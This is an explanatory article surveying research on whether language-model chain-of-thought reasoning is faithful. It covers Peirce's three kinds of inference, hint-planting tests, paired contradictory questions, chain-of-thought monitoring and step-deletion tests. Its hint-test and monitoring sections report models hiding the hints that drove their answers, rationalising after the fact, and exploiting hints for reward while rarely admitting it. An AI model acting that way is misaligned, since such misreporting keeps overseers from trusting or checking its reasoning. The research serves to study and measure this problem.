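# Deductive, inductive and abductive constraints on language-model reasoning, and whether they make it faithful

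## Three kinds of inference, and what it means for reasoning to be faithful

A large language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and the prompt can specify the form that reasoning must take. One family of formats, drawn from logic, requires the model to label each step as a deduction, an induction or an abduction and to name the premises behind it. Some versions require exactly two premises for each conclusion. Do these requirements improve the reasoning, and do they make the text a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer?

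The second question matters in practice because people already read this text as a record of the model's computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on models that reason in writing, and used GPT-4o to classify them. About 22% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects what the model did, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

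### Chain of thought

Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before or alongside its answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle whose short sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. If a user asks for the perimeter, a model will typically write that it needs all three sides, calculate the third with the Pythagorean theorem (13 cm), and add them up to get 30 cm. Early models wrote such steps mainly when the prompt asked for them, but many current models do so unprompted because their developers trained them to generate a long stretch of reasoning before a separate answer. The answer may come with a short explanation, so the benchmark *RFEval* (2026) treats reasoning, explanation and answer as separate parts of the output.

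A model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each new token depends on what came before it. When the model reaches the answer, it therefore has both the question and its own reasoning to draw on. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, give a formula for this:

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | r, x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and r is a possible chain of reasoning. The sum is over every chain the model might have written. Because the last factor depends on x as well as r, the model can base its answer on the reasoning, directly on the question, or on both.

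### Deduction, induction and abduction

In his August 1878 essay *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained the three types of inference using the example of a bag of beans. He used three sentences, which he called the rule, the case and the result. The type of inference depends on which two are the premises.

| Type | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
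|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: all the beans in this bag are white | Case: these beans came from this bag | Result: these beans are white |
| Induction | Case: these beans came from this bag | Result: these beans are white | Rule: all the beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | Rule: all the beans in this bag are white | Result: these beans are white | Case: these beans came from this bag |

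In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If every bean in the bag is white and this handful came from the bag, the handful must be white. Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule. Someone who draws a white handful might conclude that every bean in the bag is white, though there may be a black bean at the bottom. Abduction, which Peirce once called hypothesis, goes from an observation and background knowledge to a hypothesis that would explain the observation. Someone who finds white beans on a table and knows that one bag in the room holds only white beans might guess that the beans on the table came from it, though they may have come from somewhere else.

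Only the first arrangement is a valid syllogism. Swapping the conclusion with either premise gives an invalid one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* explains, but Peirce treated the two invalid forms as respectable arguments of a weaker kind. Both go beyond what their premises contain, and new information can undo them, whereas an extra premise never invalidates a valid deduction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a row, and now someone has seen them jogging together. The natural guess is that they have made up, but it loses support when we learn that they are former business partners with money matters to settle.

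For language models, Wu and colleagues give the three types formal definitions. Reasoning is deductive if each step follows logically from the question and the earlier steps, and the answer follows from the whole. Induction selects, from all the hypotheses h that fit every observed example, the one with the lowest complexity C(h):

h* = argmin C(h), subject to h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example i

Abduction selects the hypothesis H that is most probable given the observations O and the background knowledge B, provided that H and B together allow one to derive O:

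H* = argmax p(H | O, B), subject to B ∪ H ⊢ O

Requiring an abductive hypothesis to entail the facts it explains is stricter than ordinary usage. A doctor's diagnosis often does not entail the symptoms, since many diseases cause a given symptom only some of the time. Entailment is also not enough, since almost no philosopher of science now thinks that a hypothesis explains a fact merely by entailing it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*.

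### The border between induction and abduction

Deduction is fairly easy to tell from induction and abduction, but those two are much harder to tell from each other, and philosophers have argued about how to separate them for more than a century. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, compares the three types on three logical properties and finds no difference between induction and abduction on any of them. The properties are whether new information can overturn the conclusion, whether added premises can invalidate the inference, and whether the conclusion goes beyond the premises.

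One proposal, favoured by the encyclopedia's article on abduction, distinguishes abduction from induction by its appeal to explanation. Suppose someone has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour, and infers that all elephants are grey. The inference is an induction if it rests only on the observed frequency, and an abduction if the person infers the rule because it would best explain the observations. Both inferences could be written in the same words. In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman treated induction as a special case of abduction, while other writers use "induction" so broadly that it includes abduction.

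In a 1903 lecture, *MS 475-476*, Peirce admitted that he had confused abduction with a variety of induction in an earlier paper, and he said he had stopped using the syllogism to introduce the types of inference. In his later work he treated the three types as phases of inquiry. Abduction is proposing a hypothesis, deduction is working out what else should be observable if it is true, and induction is testing those predictions.

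*From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) uses this later scheme to survey how language models discover hypotheses, and the scheme changes how particular steps are labelled. In the survey's example, someone who has seen 99 white swans in Texas believes that all swans are white, then sees a black one in New York. Lowering their confidence in that belief is induction. Proposing instead that all swans in Texas are white is abduction, because it introduces a new idea. Under the 1878 bean definition, however, the Texas claim is an induction from cases to a rule.

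Writers also differ on what abduction means. For Peirce it mainly meant coming up with a hypothesis. Most philosophers now use the word for judging which hypothesis is best, and Salimi and colleagues define it as both stages in order. An instruction to "reason abductively" could therefore mean proposing a hypothesis or comparing several. Peirce's 1878 scheme has an advantage for labelling single steps, because an annotator can apply it to the written sentences without knowing whether the writer had an explanation in mind.

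### Terms for judging a step

A deductive step is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. Neither standard suits inductive or abductive steps. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that abduction becomes a fallacy when someone mistakes it for deduction.

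For non-deductive steps, the corresponding term is *support*, which is how strongly the premises favour the conclusion. A thousand white beans support the rule better than ten do. The guess about the beans on the table has less support if five bags in the room hold white beans. It is uncertain whether one measure of support can serve both induction and abduction. Peirce held that abduction has its own kind of correctness, separate from deductive validity and inductive strength, but according to The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), it is not clear that he argued for this convincingly.

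*Compliance* is whether the written reasoning is of the type the prompt specified, so it depends only on the text. Floridi and colleagues argue that language models do not perform abduction but continue text by learned association, and that the output looks abductive because so much human writing is. Even if they are right, a model can comply perfectly. A definition of compliance must also settle how to classify failed attempts, since an invalid step labelled "deduction" might count as a bad deduction or as no deduction.

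*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic can always find some input on which the two diverge, and no method would meet a yes-or-no standard.

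These properties do not always occur together, as an invented example shows. A user asks two models whether graphite is a metal and tells both to answer by deduction.

- The first model writes: "No form of carbon is a metal. Graphite is a form of carbon. So graphite is not a metal." The step is valid, sound and compliant. But the prompt also contained a note giving the answer as "no", and the model would have answered "no" whatever it had written. The reasoning is unfaithful.
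- The second model writes: "All metals conduct electricity. Graphite conducts electricity. So graphite is a metal." The step is a fallacy and the answer is wrong. Yet the model really did get its answer this way, and with a different second premise it would have answered differently. The reasoning is faithful.

The fallacy has the same form as Peirce's abduction, with a rule and a result as premises and a case as the conclusion. If the second model had concluded only that graphite might be a metal, and had called the step an abduction, it would not have made a logical error. The premises would still give the conclusion only weak support, because things other than metals conduct electricity.

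Papers do not always keep these terms separate. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for the task, but *FACT-E* (2026) defines "intra-chain faithfulness" by the logical links between steps and the correctness of their content, which is closer to validity and soundness. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the text must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning must meet the proper standards of correctness. They call the last condition soundness, using the word more broadly than logicians do. They say all four are necessary, but concede that soundness is not a strict requirement because a model can itself reason incorrectly. That concession seems right, which leaves the first three conditions.

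### Two senses of faithfulness

In its review of earlier work, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) divides tests of a whole chain of thought into two groups. Some check whether the reasoning names the factors in the prompt that influenced the answer. If a remark that a professor favours option B makes the model more likely to choose B, the reasoning should mention the remark. Others check whether the answer causally depends on the reasoning, so that changing the reasoning would change the answer.

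A causal diagram makes the difference easier to see:

question → reasoning → answer

question → answer (the direct path)

Along the upper path, the question gives rise to the reasoning and the reasoning gives rise to the answer. The direct path bypasses the reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, derive three requirements from this diagram, with P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer:

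- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little doubt about the answer. In symbols, the conditional entropy H(A | C), a measure of remaining uncertainty, is low.
- Completeness: to someone who already has the reasoning, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer. The conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: altering the reasoning alters the answer.

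The three are logically independent. The first graphite text is sufficient, since a reader can tell from it what the answer will be, but it is not necessary. Establishing necessity requires deliberately changing the reasoning (an intervention), because a transcript alone cannot show what the model would have answered otherwise.

Completeness in this technical sense is a weaker requirement than naming the cause of the answer. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line to the triangle problem, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model copies the sum into its last step and answers 32 cm without mentioning where the figure came from. They consider this unfaithful because the stated steps are not the real reason for the answer. The text could still pass the information measure, because it contains the figure 32 and the prompt may add nothing further. The answer may even depend on the text,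 if the model takes the figure from its own last step.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, discuss cases where a hint influences the answer through the reasoning, but the reasoning never mentions the hint. They would call such a text incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, since any verbal account has to compress a computation spread across the network. This is a fair defence of free-form chain of thought, which isn't presented as a complete list of influences. It is weaker where the format requires the model to cite its premises. If the model writes "from premises 1 and 2" but the real ground was a line in the prompt that appears in neither premise, the citation is false.

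The opposite case is also possible. A model could write "the professor favours B, so the answer is B", which names the true cause of its answer. If someone deleted that sentence, the model could still answer B, because the professor's remark is still in the prompt.

A rule about inference types and premises acts on the first arrow, from question to reasoning. It may well produce better-supported steps, but the direct path from question to answer stays open as long as the model has access to the question while it writes the answer. *CASE* (2026) treats an answer that depends only on the reasoning as ideal but difficult to achieve in ordinary language, and aims instead to strengthen the second arrow, from reasoning to answer, and suppress the direct path. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that a method's built-in transparency is a claim that needs the same tests as any other explanation.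 They argue that asking people whether the reasoning looks right does not test faithfulness, because human judgement measures plausibility.

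## Tests that plant a hint in the question

To test whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, experimenters often add a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion. They then know one of the answer's real causes, which makes an inaccurate explanation easier to catch.

### How the test works

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option, usually a wrong one.
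3. Keep only the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those cases have reasoning that mentions the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is the percentage of switches to the hinted option in which the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose a researcher puts 100 questions to a model, then repeats them with a line saying that a professor favours a wrong option. The model keeps its answer on 68 questions, switches to the professor's option on 30, and switches to some other option on 2. If the reasoning mentions the professor in 12 of the 30 switches to the professor's option, the rate is 12/30, or 40%.

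That 40% is the share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning mentions the hint, not the share of the reasoning that is true. The reasoning in the 18 answers that don't mention it might still be mostly accurate about chemistry, and the test gives no information about the 70 responses that the hint did not change.

Some of the switches may also be accidental, because models sometimes answer differently when asked the same question twice. If 6 of the 100 answers would have changed anyway, spread evenly over the three other options, then 2 of the 30 switches had nothing to do with the professor. Among the other 28, the rate is 12/28, or 43%. Accidental switches distort the rate more when a hint rarely works, because they make up a larger share of the switches.

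### From the first tests to reasoning models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority figure or putting the right answers in a regular position. These features swayed the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the reasoning never mentioned them. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* (2024), takes the result as evidence for the direct path from question to answer, because the answer changes with the biasing feature while the relevant part of the reasoning stays roughly the same.

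In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six types of hint on questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rate of acknowledgement modestly before the gains levelled off. When such training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

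*Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. All the hints pointed to wrong options. One hint only reordered the options so that the hinted one came first, and it produced 186 switches. The other five were text and together produced 10,276. The table gives the acknowledgement rate for those five according to two classifiers: Claude Sonnet 4 acting as a judge, and a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models.

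| Hint | What the model sees | Switched answers | Claude judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that it chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags that contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The answer that an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
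| Unethical | An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By the Claude judge's count, models acknowledged hints least often when the hints put social pressure on them and most often when the hints involved breaking rules. Models may be more likely to mention a hint that seems improper. Young cites a related result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

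The models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judges applied different criteria. Any of these could have contributed, but the study cannot separate their effects. Such a rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, hints and classifier that produced it.

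### What counts as mentioning the hint

The last two columns of the table differ by 43 percentage points for the professor's opinion, although they describe the same texts. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, traces the gap to two definitions of acknowledging a hint. The keyword search looks for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and counts any match as an acknowledgement. The panel votes only on texts without a match. The Claude judge reads every text and assesses whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The keyword search alone gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 74.4%.

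A typical disputed text mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and concludes that it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the Claude judge does not, because the text presents the professor's view as a coincidence. Among the sycophancy cases, 883 passed the keyword-and-panel test but failed the Claude judge, while only 2 failed the test but passed the judge. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

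Young considers both readings defensible. A bare mention is enough to warn someone that an outside hint was present, but the stricter reading is better for someone who wants a true account of why the model answered B. The model had given a different answer without the professor's remark, so a text that presents B as the product of independent analysis is probably wrong about the cause. The stricter judge can also err, and Young had no human labels to check it against. When Zaman and Srivastava compared their model judge with manual annotations, the two agreed 80% of the time.

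The ranking of models within a single study can also depend on the classifier, even when every model is scored with the same one. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the keyword-and-panel classifier (98.9%) but seventh with the Claude judge (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third.

### Reasoning text and final answer

A hint may appear in a model's reasoning but not in its answer to the user, or the reverse. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 hint-driven responses from the same 12 models and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

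| Where hint-related words appear | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Most of the acknowledgements appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whose reasoning contained hint-related words in 93% of 819 responses, while its answers never did. Qwen3.5-27B usually repeated them in its answers, and only 19.6% of its responses had them in the reasoning alone. The pattern also varied with the type of hint. When models followed the professor, 58.8% of responses had such words in both places, but when they followed their own supposed earlier answer, 72.2% had them only in the reasoning.

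These figures probably overstate how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The keywords include "consistent", "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are common in scientific writing, and reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens has many more chances of an accidental match than a short answer. A model could write that a result is "consistent" with a law of chemistry and be counted as acknowledging the consistency hint. Young notes the opposite risk, that a keyword search misses paraphrases. The gap between the reasoning and the answer is too large to dismiss, especially for GPT-OSS-120B, but the figure of 11.8% with no acknowledgement in either is likely too low. By the Claude judge's stricter standard, about 30% of the hint-driven cases had no acknowledgement.

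### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

All of these results come from prompts altered to mislead a model. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", filtered so that giving both questions the same answer would be a contradiction, and had each model answer every question ten times.

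In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and the response reproduced in the paper correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When the question was reversed, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 runs. The response shown for that version left out the hemispheres and argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each response looks reasonable by itself, and the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

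A pair had to meet three conditions to count as unfaithful:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5%.
- The version it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget at 0.04%, or two pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly with the largest budget. It invented grounds for answering some questions that it had declined to answer with the short budget for lack of information.

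R1's 0.37% and the 39% from Chen and colleagues are compatible because they have different denominators. Chen and colleagues divide only by hint-driven answers, so every case includes a known influence the model could disclose. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, and in most of them the model may not have had a bias strong enough to affect the answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as rationalisation, in which the model first leans towards yes or no and then constructs an argument for that answer, but they concede that they have not established the direction of cause. The wording of a question may instead change which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer, in which case the reasoning could be faithful but wrong. Two findings count against this explanation. For a typical model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs used the same facts in both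 versions and changed only the argument. The researchers could also partly detect the leaning in the model's internal activations before the reasoning began. But in another 52% of pairs only the facts differed, so recall could still explain those. The researchers also estimate that about 2% of their questions are still ambiguous after filtering, so the lowest rates may not reflect unfaithfulness.

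The same researchers also found models reaching correct answers to competition mathematics problems through steps that do not follow. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. This step is an induction from a single case, presented as a deduction. In a separate conversation, the model judged the step invalid. The text is arguably unfaithful because it claims an examination that appears nowhere in it.

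### Whether the omission matters

Zaman and Srivastava's objection that leaving out a hint makes reasoning incomplete, rather than unfaithful, comes with an experiment. In three small models, at least 80% of hint-driven answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then sampled 128 responses per question and asked how likely it was that at least one of several attempts would mention it. If c of the n hint-driven samples mention the hint, the probability of finding a mention among k of them is:

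1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure for gemma-3-4b-it approached 90% at 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint comes from compression, because a model that could not report the hint would not start doing so with more samples.

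The experiment does show that a model that omits the hint in one response may mention it in another. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, and someone who reads a single response would still find no mention of it 87% of the time.

*Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* suggests that a hint can nudge a model's choices as it reasons without being mentioned. The resulting reasoning remains plausible, and it is hard to find logical holes in it. If so, checking each step for validity would not reveal the hint's influence, because the steps can all be valid even when the unstated hint determines which ones the model takes.

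The evaluation organisation METR accepts that models omit hints but argues that their reasoning can still be useful for oversight. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model needs for hard tasks but not for easy ones. There is little reason for a hint such as "the answer is A" to appear in the chain of thought, because using it takes no working out, but a hint that requires calculation should appear there.

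METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to mathematics problems that the models could not otherwise solve. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, which made lucky guesses unlikely. METR also used a more lenient standard, which counts reasoning as faithful if it shows the calculation, even if the model misstates where the calculation came from. For example, if a clue reads "7 + 8 × 2", a model meets this standard by writing that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three where a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Under the strict standard, which requires the model to admit using the clue, the models were still unreliable, even on complex clues.

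METR also gave another model the problem and the reasoning, without the clue, and asked it to detect whether the first model had used one. This detector caught 99.3% of the solutions that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that did not. The results are strong but have limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR made the models use them with what it calls a rather unnatural prompt, which it acknowledges may also have made them mention the clues more often. The solutions that used a clue were also for problems the model could not solve, and the rest were for problems it could, so the detector may partly have been recognising failed attempts. If only one run in 1,000 used a clue, a 3.8% false-alarm rate would produce about 38 false alarms for each real case.

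Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, found a similar divide in 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used questions that the models could usually answer correctly and compared simple hints with coded ones, such as "the letter (X + D) mod 4", where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. Here X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C. Every model followed simple hints without mentioning them more often than it chose the same wrong option without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. (OpenAI shows users only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the hint.) For coded hints, the largest difference was 5 points, and models that followed them generally wrote out the decoding.

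Dhoot and Hao point out that the experiment cannot show whether the models ignored the coded hints because they could not decode them or because they were unwilling to use them. They also measured how much each model needed written reasoning to decode a hint, which varied by model and task. Most models could not multiply large numbers without writing, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could. Almost all the models could solve short deductive puzzles, with one to three constraints on the right option, without writing. When a model writes out a deduction that short, this is no evidence that it needed the text to reach the answer.

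## Tests that change or delete written reasoning steps

In the hint tests, researchers edit the question and look for a trace of the edit in the reasoning. In another family of tests, they leave the question unchanged, edit the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes. These tests examine the arrow from reasoning to answer in the causal diagram. If a model gives the same answer after researchers delete a step from its reasoning or insert an error into one, the answer may not have depended on that step.

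### The original four tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked with a model of 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, about four sentences long on average, and edited them in four ways:

- Truncation: cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer immediately.
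- Inserted mistake: have a model rewrite one sentence so that it contains an error, then let the original model continue from there.
- Paraphrase: have a model that cannot see the question reword the beginning of the chain, then let the original model continue.
- Filler: replace the whole chain with rows of dots.

In one example, the model's answer clearly depended on its written reasoning. In the question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. After an inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

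For truncation and inserted mistakes, the researchers plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the edit, and used the area above the curve as a score. A score of 0 means that the edits never changed the answer. Four of the eight benchmarks show the range:

| Benchmark | Truncation score | Mistake score | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
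| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three benchmarks where it had the least effect. On LogiQA, the model relied on its reasoning fairly heavily but gained almost nothing from it.

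The dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone does not explain why reasoning helped this model. Paraphrasing left accuracy about the same, which counts against the idea that the model was hiding useful information in its choice of words.

Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight benchmarks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Larger models also depended less on reasoning in addition problems, as did models given easier sums. A model that can already answer a question has little need for written reasoning, which fits METR's later distinction between easy and hard tasks.

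Lanham and colleagues interpreted such results cautiously because they could not independently observe the model's internal process. They also noted that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful. An unchanged answer after an inserted mistake is also ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the mistake in the text that followed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) identifies both faithful and unfaithful recoveries of this kind, which a count of unchanged answers does not separate, and reports evidence that they come from distinct mechanisms.

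### Deleting one step at a time

Truncation removes everything after a certain point, so it cannot isolate a single step. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, instead split a response into sentences and treat each as a step. They delete one sentence, show the model the question with the remaining sentences, and record its answer. They repeat this for every sentence, and then show the model the question with each sentence on its own. This gives two measures and a combined score:

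necessity = share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer

sufficiency = share of sentences that alone recover the original answer

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose a response has six sentences. Deleting either of two sentences changes the answer, and one sentence is enough to recover it alone. Necessity is 2/6, sufficiency is 1/6, and the score is 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.28. For OpenAI's o4-mini on a benchmark of film reviews, where the model decides whether a review is positive or negative, necessity was 0.883 and sufficiency 0.016:

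0.883 × (1 − 0.016) = 0.883 × 0.984 = 0.869

A score near 1 means nearly every sentence is needed and almost none is enough alone. The researchers tested 16 models on up to six tasks. The table gives results for seven of the models on the reviews and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Reviews: score | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency | Maths: score |
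|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 0.222 | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 0.146 | 28.4% | 70.5% | 0.084 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 0.034 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 0.013 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 0.000 | 15.7% | 83.1% | 0.027 |
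| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |

Necessity was below 20% for 11 of the 15 models with results on the reviews and 7 of the 13 with results on the mathematics problems. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high scores to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

They also compared each model's accuracy with and without written reasoning, and sorted 22 pairs of model and task into three patterns, using cutoffs of a 20-point gain in accuracy and 20% necessity.

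- Genuine reasoning (7 pairs): reasoning improves accuracy, and single steps matter. Nemotron-Ultra gained 43 points on the mathematics problems, with 89% necessity.
- Scaffolding (6 pairs): reasoning improves accuracy, but single steps do not matter. Kimi-K2.5 gained 94 points on the same problems, with 1% necessity.
- Decoration (9 pairs): reasoning does not improve accuracy much, and single steps do not matter. GPT-OSS-120B gained 6 points on the reviews, with 0.3% necessity.

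Some of the figures behind these patterns are implausible. A review has only two possible labels, and the model could see the review in every test, so random guessing would recover the original answer about half the time. But o4-mini recovered it only 1.6% of the time. The most likely explanation is that many of its outputs contained no answer that the scoring program could read. The program would then have counted these outputs as changed answers when a sentence was deleted and as failed recoveries when only one sentence was kept, which would produce both high necessity and low sufficiency. Shuffling the sentences was also recorded as changing 91% of o4-mini's answers on the reviews.

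Kimi-K2.5's 94-point gain has a similar problem. Without written reasoning, the model scored 2% on the mathematics problems and 3% on the reviews, and it scored 0% on both when the researchers tried three other versions of the prompt. They conclude that it cannot answer without reasoning, but a model that was only guessing would score about 50% on the reviews. The scoring program had already caused one such error on a news-classification task, where an early version gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73% and the corrected version gave 3.5%.

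Unreadable outputs raise the necessity figures, so the low figures are less likely to be distorted than the high ones. The sufficiency figures also need care, because when a single sentence appears to recover the answer, the model may have got it by rereading the review. Claude Opus was 5 points more accurate on the reviews without reasoning than with it, so it could answer from the review alone.

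### Redundant steps

A model can use its written reasoning and still get a low necessity score. Suppose a model multiplies 15 by 12 and writes two sentences: "15 × 10 + 15 × 2 = 180" and "As a check, 12 × 12 + 3 × 12 = 180." If either sentence is deleted, the other remains, and the model still answers 180. Necessity is zero, although the model may have taken its answer from one sentence and would have used the other if that one were missing. Deleting both would be a better test of whether it needed either.

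A reasoning step can also be redundant because it repeats a fact from the question, which the model can still read after the step is deleted.

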